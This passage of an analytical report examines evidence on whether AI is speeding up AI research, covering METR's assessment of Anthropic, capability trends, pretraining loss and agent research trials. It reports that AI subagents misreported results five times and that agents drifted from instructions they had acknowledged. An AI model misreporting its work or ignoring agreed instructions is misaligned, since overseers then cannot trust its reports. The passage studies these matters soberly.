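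### A slow baseline and a large jump

The baseline in METR's comparison runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Part of that period was relatively slow for Anthropic, and METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons the true acceleration could be lower. If the index had risen by 12 points a year in the first half of the baseline and 18 in the second, the average would be 15. A recent pace of 28.5 points a year would then be 1.9 times the average, but only about 1.6 times the second-half pace.

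METR's baseline also stops where the suspected acceleration starts, while Google's two-year trend runs up to October 2026. If Anthropic had compared its last year with its two-year average, a pace 1.9 times as fast as the year before would have looked only 1.3 times as fast. The two companies' findings still differ widely, since an acceleration that sharp should also be visible in Google's chart, but the choice of dates could explain some of the difference between "no significant acceleration" and "twice as fast".

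The choice of models matters just as much. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic calculated that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. But Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, was only about one point above the trend. Mythos is a bigger class of model than Opus, so its score could reflect a single jump, after which progress continued at the old rate.

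As with Argon, only later models can show whether that happened. If the pace had permanently doubled, a Mythos model six months later would be 12.6 points above the old line instead of 5.8. METR could include models that Anthropic never released, and it dated each by the day most employees could start using it. Adding them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 and, according to Brinsa, made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

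There may have been both a jump and a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had a Claude model redraw METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the points quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised the multiple to 1.69. If there was a jump as well as a steeper slope, extrapolating from 1.9 will overestimate progress over the coming year, unless there is another jump.

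dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. In that case they add little independent evidence of a steeper trend. dprkay still thinks that METR is right about the current pace, but that for much of 2026 the acceleration was closer to 1.5, and allows that the whole pattern may be noise, since the error bars are very large.

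### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. A pace of 1.9 exceeds the old pace by 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. If AI's help had been the only thing to change, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The other causes alone would have produced a pace of 1.18. This calculation assumes that the causes' effects add up, which is only roughly right because better tools and better training methods probably make each other more useful. The answer also depends on two uncertain numbers, as the table shows.

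| Overall acceleration | Pace from AI alone, if AI caused 50% of the excess | Pace from AI alone, if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure what did. dprkay finds this hard to reconcile with how far Mythos Preview scored above Opus 4.7, and suggests that Mythos may have been on Anthropic's usual compute trend while Opus 4.7 was well below it.

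The researchers METR interviewed gave different explanations for the acceleration. One said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, which put people off some experiments, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, METR quotes eleven researchers, two of whom mention hiring. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Brinsa reports that staff disagreed on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR treated staff's informal reports of a twelvefold speed-up in their own work as very loose evidence.

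Hiring can explain a break in the trend only if Anthropic began hiring faster, because the earlier trend already reflected steady staff growth. METR saw the headcount figures and could check this, but others outside Anthropic can't.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" in that direction. Most of the AI-caused acceleration must therefore come from AI helping people, which makes the 80% estimate more surprising than if agents were already running whole projects.

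The main rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted a better way of training its models. METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist goes further and questions why anyone should credit coding agents, since Anthropic could simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration was about the same size as OpenAI's and appears in both Epoch AI's public index and the AECI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

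This argument explains the timing and size of the break well. It can also explain a year of steady, faster progress without any help from AI, since OpenAI's progress stayed roughly linear after its own break. METR responds that AI has since become the main cause, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area, so it was better placed than nostalgebraist to judge how much a new training method had contributed, but readers cannot check its conclusion for themselves.

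Future data could favour one explanation over the other. If AI is the main cause, the trend should keep getting steeper as the tools improve. A new training method would more likely produce a straight line, or one that flattens as the easiest gains run out. dprkay's reading of an acceleration of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 now would fit AI as the cause, but it is based on only a few data points.

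### What Anthropic withheld

METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful, because a capability index combines the effects of better methods and bigger training runs.

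Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine.

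The stated reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of a new training technique would help competitors. But such a technique is also the main alternative to AI as an explanation of the acceleration, so the redactions would tend to hide evidence for that alternative even if Anthropic did not consider their effect on the argument. Full publication would not end the dispute, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to read it.

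Anthropic also dropped one part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The missing result could matter for explaining why Anthropic's models improved, as well as for safety. If Anthropic had moved chips from safety research to experiments on capabilities, which nobody has reported, its models could have improved faster without more help from AI or faster growth in training compute.

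Another weakness is that METR used Anthropic's benchmarks, which are increasingly saturated. They have fewer difficult questions left for the newest models, whose results matter most for the recent slope. Saturation can exaggerate gains as well as hide them, so it could bias the estimate in either direction.

METR says the true acceleration could be higher than a factor of two if AI is closer to automating the research than the evidence suggests. It could be lower if factors other than AI contributed more, or if the baseline was unusually slow. The role of other factors affects how much AI contributed more than how fast the models improved, so METR seems to be addressing both questions at once.

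METR's ties to Anthropic included free use of its models and a job offer that one team member declined. Free use is normal for METR, which says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and tokens. The need for future access may put more pressure on METR than either of these ties. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect the access companies give it later, which gives it a reason to go easy on them. However, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's redactions and gave a higher figure than Anthropic had.

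Anthropic had mixed incentives. Chan and Huamani point out that it invited METR in while preparing to sell shares, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called during the assessment for the industry to slow down. Rapid progress may attract investors, but a company that announces a doubling also has to admit that it may have crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

### Anthropic's own estimates and its threshold

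In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. It did not base this argument on a figure for overall acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because most of its tests were already saturated. In its original review, METR judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument ignored the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. It accepted the conclusion anyway, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields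 by itself.

Two months later, acceleration was the main issue. In its documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the AECI was rising between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast as before, depending on where the trend line bent. The range was wide because when a line bends shortly before its last point, the slope after the bend depends almost entirely on that point. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the documentation, converted the jump since Opus 4.6 into a rise in time horizon from about 12 hours to 87 in two months. Opus 4.7 then came out close to the old trend, which showed the risk of inferring a new rate of progress from a single model.

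In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also saw a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

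Anthropic's public wording was defensible if its central estimate was between 1.9 and 2, but it made a close call sound like a clear negative. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at 2, so it mattered which side the estimate fell on. METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

Later estimates did not rise steadily. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, while a document for one of its small Haiku models gave about 1.7. A lower bound of 1.5 is compatible with 1.97, so Anthropic had not necessarily changed its estimate. At the start of November, the company wrote in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

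Cotra concludes from METR's assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold. The policy requires AI to be a plausible cause of the doubling in pace, but not the only cause. METR's figures can therefore meet the threshold even though AI alone accounts for only a 1.7-fold increase.

The baseline is the weaker part of Cotra's case. METR compared the current pace with an average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In the example with a slow half and a fast half, the current pace was 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fast half. However, AI was already helping somewhat by 2025, and a baseline without that help might have been slower, which would raise the ratio. Cotra's case also requires Anthropic's index to represent progress in all capabilities, including those that are hard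 to grade. Cotra may well be right, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends far to either side of two, and on the public evidence the odds are close to even that Anthropic has doubled its pace in the sense its policy requires.

### Why forecasters disagreed about the news

Cotra calls METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts in which even the most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. They now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace even the best human researchers with AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change.

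Mowshowitz was not surprised, and found it odd that so many others were. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and six weeks earlier the Opus 5.5 documentation had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. In a later essay, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that some people are now overreacting. He agrees that AI could take over AI research in 2027 but puts the chance below 50%. Davidson thinks METR's findings make it much more likely that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderately more likely that progress would then keep accelerating by itself.

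After a measurement seemed to show an outcome they had given a 4% chance, Lifland and colleagues mostly revised their forecast. But the measurement could be wrong instead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR said a true overall acceleration of 1.3 would not surprise it. If that is the true figure and AI caused 80% of the excess over 1, the pace from AI alone is 1.24, near the middle of Greenblatt's range.

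## Capability trends compared across developers

METR's estimate of a doubling covers one company, which withheld much of the evidence behind it. If AI is speeding up AI research in general, other developers' models should be improving faster too, and this should be visible in public scores. Several data series allow at least a partial check. They show that models improve much faster now than in 2023, but in most of them the main change came in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much research.

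### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI used published scores to test four measures for acceleration and found it in three. The measures were the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizons, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.

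Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, representing progress at a constant rate, and another was a line that could bend once. Four steepened gradually, and one was a hyperbola that rose to infinity at a finite date. The last used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

A flexible curve will fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it started with models released up to June 2024, predicted scores over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. It also tried several ways of choosing the models, including one that filled in the days between record-setting releases, because otherwise more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

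Across the three measures that accelerated, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved faster. On each individual measure, though, some of the steepening curves predicted about as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training for.

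The choice of curve matters because, as with Anthropic's index, a trend that keeps getting steeper would point to AI speeding up research, while a single break would point to a new training method. The result favours a new training method, but only weakly, because the steepening curves did almost as well and the winning curve depended on hindsight. Nobody in early 2024 would have known to fit a separate line to reasoning models.

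A new training method can look like acceleration caused by AI even if it doesn't raise the long-run pace of progress. Suppose a developer's models gain ten points a year, and a new method adds eight points once. The models gain 18 points in the year the developer adopts it, and an analyst whose data end that year will report that progress is 1.8 times as fast. The next year, the gain returns to ten points. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a jump and then also kept improving faster. But that too can happen without AI's help, because a new method creates new improvements that are easy to find.

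A trend through the industry's best models follows whichever developer is ahead, so it also doesn't show that developers adopted the method at different times. When nostalgebraist split the ECI by developer, the 2024 bend turned out to be OpenAI speeding up and overtaking the others. Anthropic sped up later and then took the lead. Each company roughly doubled its pace once, so the industry is not moving four times as fast as before 2024.

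### Why 1.9 falls to 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration on the AECI fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the difference.

One possibility is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was. Even a small error could have this effect. Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year for 19 months and then by 28.5 points in the next year, 1.9 times as fast. If the model's score at the turning point was three points too low, the earlier pace was about 17 points a year and the later one 25.5, a ratio of 1.5.

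The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A developer can raise a model's scores by training it on problems similar to those in the benchmarks, without making it much better at anything else. If other developers do more of this, their scores exaggerate what their models can do and distort the comparison. In that case, 1.9 is the better estimate for Anthropic; if instead the earlier figures were too low, the true value is closer to 1.4.

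Timing may also contribute. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it includes OpenAI's speed-up, and most of the baseline for all developers already reflects OpenAI's faster pace. That makes any later acceleration look smaller. Alternatively, the other developers may have sped up less than Anthropic over the past year, as Google DeepMind's steady GCI would suggest.

Outsiders found a similar gap in the spring. Todd reports that Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index, while outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. A reader of his essay pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's data, and that the ECI chart only converted the scores to allow comparison with models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, and Todd thought it might just have caught up. A developer that is catching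 up improves faster than before, even if the best available models do not.

### Time horizons

METR measures time horizons on public models itself, so its results don't depend on how developers score their own models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

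Whether that is an acceleration depends on the baseline. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before the 2024 break, when the doubling time was about seven months, but only 1.1 times as fast as after the break, when the doubling time was four months. Time horizons therefore give strong evidence that progress is faster than in 2023, but little evidence of another large acceleration in the past year.

Capability trends might miss an acceleration because long tasks are hard to measure. Such tasks are scarce, and METR has often had to guess how long they would take a person. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its test suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, got an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to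 66 hours. At the current rate, time horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

Based on the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra concluded in March that a January forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was much too low. By November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, close to the forecast, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a time horizon based on tasks with checkable answers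 probably overstates how much of that work the models can do.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), one of two reanalyses of the trend, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would not change the doubling time if it scaled every horizon equally. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not check. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, which would understate the newest models' horizons.

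Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed this easier range by early 2025. Because some of the earlier growth was easier to achieve, comparing doubling times may understate how much progress has sped up since.

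Time horizons could also rise sharply without any change in the pace of research. Todd describes the idea that a model that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes could handle a two-month task almost as easily as a two-week one. A reader objected that junior programmers who can finish multi-week tasks alone still can't run a huge project, and this seems right for much of AI research.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

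A much sharper break appears in pretraining data. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls as the model gives more probability to the text that comes next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses, hoping developers would adopt the measure for shared safety standards.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same portion of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to the Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*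 (Techkoll, 2026).

Much of the sevenfold ratio comes from a slow baseline. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation for the break that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, came a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together at once. With its pretraining problems solved, OpenAI could put computing power it already had into a series of larger runs. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. Three years at the old rate plus nine months at the new one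 would lower the loss by about 0.18 in total, or just under 0.05 a year if the progress had arrived evenly. On gw's account, that average describes the underlying research better than either slope.

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the data may not be corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the chunks a model predicts. That change came with GPT-4o, so it could distort the baseline but not create a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, though OpenAI concedes that there is little test data.

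Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break at the point where OpenAI's models would have suddenly begun improving seven times as fast, though a speedup like that should show up in benchmark scores. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, and gains in that skill raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for the reasoning model o3, two older OpenAI models with about the same loss. Loss did not reflect that advance, so it can't measure overall acceleration in 2026 either.

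Anthropic followed with its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster this year, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss never went flat beforehand. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. If loss is falling faster at both companies, an accident at OpenAI explains less of the trend, but both could have gained from better chips or from similar ideas about pretraining.

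### Looking for a break in discoveries

If AI makes research faster, more discoveries should appear in public, whoever makes them. In an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used AI agents to gather and analyse records of discoveries in several fields, looking for a change in slope around January 2026. They warn that mistakes probably remain.

The sharpest rise was in disclosed software vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed nine in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count went from six to 39 by early August. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used rose far less, and some of the increase in disclosures may reflect how much people now spend looking for vulnerabilities.

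In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush thought an acceleration was likely but hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. In 2026, AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, which they counted as weak evidence of an acceleration.

The records closest to AI research showed no clear change. Cunningham and Rush followed seven series on the efficiency of algorithms, including a chess engine that has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013. The most relevant is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. AI had made five of the improvements, which together made up a fairly small share of the progress. However, the pace picked up in September 2025 after eight quiet months,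 and contestants may have used AI without crediting it. In a similar contest for an image classifier, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which was not unusual by past standards.

Unlike capability indexes, both contests fix the hardware, so more chips can't explain a new record. They are still weak evidence about laboratories, because a contest where training time has already fallen by a factor of several hundred may have few easy gains left, and a company that finds a better algorithm has good reason to keep it secret. Cunningham and Rush consider it quite plausible that such discoveries are coming faster inside the companies.

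The series differ in which explanations they can separate, and all of them have gaps in coverage:

| Series | What it helps to separate | What it leaves mixed together | Developers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's four measures | A new training method from steadily compounding progress | Computing power, benchmark tuning and AI assistance | Those that never set records; one version uses only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
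| AECI with all developers | Anthropic's own acceleration from an industry-wide one | All four causes, though the gap hints at benchmark tuning | Others' unreleased models |
| Time horizons | Real gains from generous scoring by developers | All four causes | Any whose models METR has not tested |
| Pretraining loss | Pretraining gains from reinforcement learning and benchmark tuning | Computing power, better pretraining methods and AI assistance | All except OpenAI and Anthropic |
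| Public discoveries | Better algorithms from more computing power, where hardware is fixed | AI assistance and human work, where nobody credits the AI | None by design, but all unpublished work |

Outsiders most need to separate the effect of computing power from other causes of capability gains, but they usually can't. If they knew how much each developer had used to train each model, they could subtract its usual effect from the scores. The remainder would still combine the effects of new methods and AI's help, because AI may have helped to find those methods.

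### How late public models are

Suppose a company gives its researchers a much better model in January, and their rate of progress immediately doubles. New ideas take three months to reach a large training run, and the company needs another three to train, test and release the result, so the first public model to benefit appears in July. With the scatter assumed earlier for Google's index, outsiders would need to see four months' worth of the faster research to tell it from chance. They would detect the doubling in November, ten months after it began.

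Developers also delay releasing their best models, or never release them. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that Mowshowitz reads as a further step beyond GPT-6.2, and Cotra and Denain left it out of their fitted trend. METR's estimate for Anthropic would have been lower without the company's unreleased models.

A released model may differ from the one a company's own researchers use. METR's discovery note quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which describes measures to limit the model's help with "frontier LLM development", such as building systems for pretraining. Outside tests of the public version on AI research could therefore reflect these limits as well as the model's ability.

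Public scores also come only from research that produced a model worth releasing. If a company ran twice as many projects as before and abandoned most of them, its released models would reflect only the ones that worked.

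## Failed, abandoned and interrupted research

Counts of code and agent use include failed projects, which capability trends leave out, but they don't separate failures from successes. Failure rates matter when judging whether AI speeds up research. If AI halved the time a project takes but also halved the share of projects that work, a laboratory would have as many successes a year as before, even though each successful project took half as long.

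A negative cycle is a research cycle that used AI and failed, ended early, or brought no faster progress than before. There are at least five kinds, and outsiders know much more about some than others:

| What goes wrong | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| An AI agent's project fails | Detailed accounts of a few projects, mostly from academics |
| An idea works in small tests but not in a large model | Almost nothing about particular ideas |
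| A company abandons a training run, or the model disappoints | News reports, mostly from unnamed staff |
| A generation of models stays on the old trend despite heavy use of AI | Index scores, such as Google's steady GCI |
| A company stops work for safety or security | OpenAI's own figures for the summer of 2026 |

### Two research questions for an agent

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a test they call a shadow evaluation. An agent tried to answer the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper had spent months on the same problem, and they graded the agent's result as they would a conference submission. Most earlier tests instead gave agents a score to improve.

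The team used two papers. One was about whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be split into traits that researchers could measure and control by changing the model's internal weights. The other was about an alarm that would go off when TabPFN, a model for data in tables, became less accurate because new data differed from old. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 on its extra-high reasoning setting, inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips, and full access to the web. The original authors helped set the budgets.

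The graders rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The graders liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled the graders' own early ideas, and found a few minor results interesting.

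The agents failed at the next stage, and Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring problems in the logs. One was poor judgement about how much evidence a good paper needs. The agents dismissed promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the TabPFN run, the agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no approach of this type could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

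The agents were also uncreative when their research designs ran into trouble. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper. This subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither agent dropped its failing approach and started again, although both had the time and the tools to do so.

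The agents' poor awareness of their time and budget made this worse. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both also gradually stopped following instructions they had acknowledged at the start. Their papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

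The agents did not cheat in any significant way. They dropped attractive claims when the results contradicted them. Seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about cherry-picking beforehand had expected the agents to do it. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

To check whether Claude or OpenClaw was to blame, the team gave the TabPFN question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex. It made nearly all the same mistakes, although it did find a real-world dataset. It managed its budget badly in a different way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. After two pilot runs, the team had also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the OpenClaw setup. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems.

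### How much two rejections prove

The scores alone are weak evidence. Before the runs, the team asked twelve collaborators how likely an agent was to earn at least a "weak accept", and their median answer was 30%. If each paper had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time. Even an agent that succeeded three times out of four would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. Similar mistakes appeared in all five runs, counting the pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, and this is stronger evidence than the scores.

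The graders were coauthors of the study who knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They published the reviews and survey answers so that others could check. Some coauthors disagree that the agents lacked creativity, and instead see faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results.

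Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had limited its help with frontier AI research. The agents also had far less time and computing power than the original authors. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more of either would have helped, because the agents did not use up what they had and the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data.

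A laboratory can gain from agents that fail this test. A researcher who checked on the TabPFN agent after 14 hours could have redirected it and kept its engineering work. The failures were also cheap. Each agent used less than $1,500 worth of Claude, while the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use the most tokens each use more than $7,000 worth a day. Expert review costs more, because judging one of these papers properly takes days. AI reviewers could remove that cost if they could tell good research from bad. The reviewing subagent rejected every draft, but all the drafts were poor, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

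It is also unclear how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended questions of this kind. If most of it comes from improving known scores, which agents do well, the two rejections are weak evidence about the pace of progress. They matter more for forecasts in which agents take over whole projects and people only judge the results. They are also a reason for caution about Anthropic's figure of 76% success on its most open-ended coding sessions, because completing a session for a user is much easier than running a research project for a week.

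### Small tests and large models

Some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, but companies almost never publish which ideas fail this way. Nguyen's review of the TabPFN paper describes a similar problem. The agent's alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two tests differed in how realistic the data were rather than in model size, but the easier test was misleading in the same way.

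AI could make such failures more common by making small tests cheaper. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which ten are good, and the tests pass every good idea and a tenth of the bad ones. Ten good ideas and nine bad ones pass. Now suppose that with AI they test 400 ideas, of which only 20 are good. This time 20 good ideas and 38 bad ones pass. If the laboratory can afford only 19 large runs, it will find ten good ideas without AI and, on average, six or seven with it. If AI instead helped researchers choose better ideas to test, such failures would become less common.

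### Behemoth and Gemini 3.5 Pro

Meta internally planned to release Behemoth, the flagship of its Llama 4 family, in April 2025, but moved the date to June and then to the autumn or later. Capital Brief, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that training problems had delayed the model, and that people inside Meta questioned whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release. Nusca (2025) points out that Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so outsiders would not have known about the delays without the leaks. According to a later *New York Times* report, summarised by Analytics India Magazine, Meta finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal performance. The teams working on it stopped running tests after Meta announced a new superintelligence laboratory.

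Little is publicly known about how much Meta used AI to develop Behemoth. The coding tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down in METR's trial, so they probably gave Meta's engineers little help. Behemoth is therefore weak evidence about AI-assisted research, though it does show that an expensive run can fail.

Gemini 3.5 Pro is a better test, because Google was using AI heavily by 2026. In May, Google wrote in *Gemini 3.5* that it was already using 3.5 Pro internally and looked forward to releasing it the next month. It had not done so by mid-July, when *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that coding was part of the reason for the delay. *谷歌大跌5%* (杨), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that Google had refreshed the training data in late June to improve the model's coding, with disappointing results. The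 model was still unreleased on 3 September. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google had discarded candidates because they did not improve enough on its smaller Flash models. The next large model Google released was Gemini 4 Argon.

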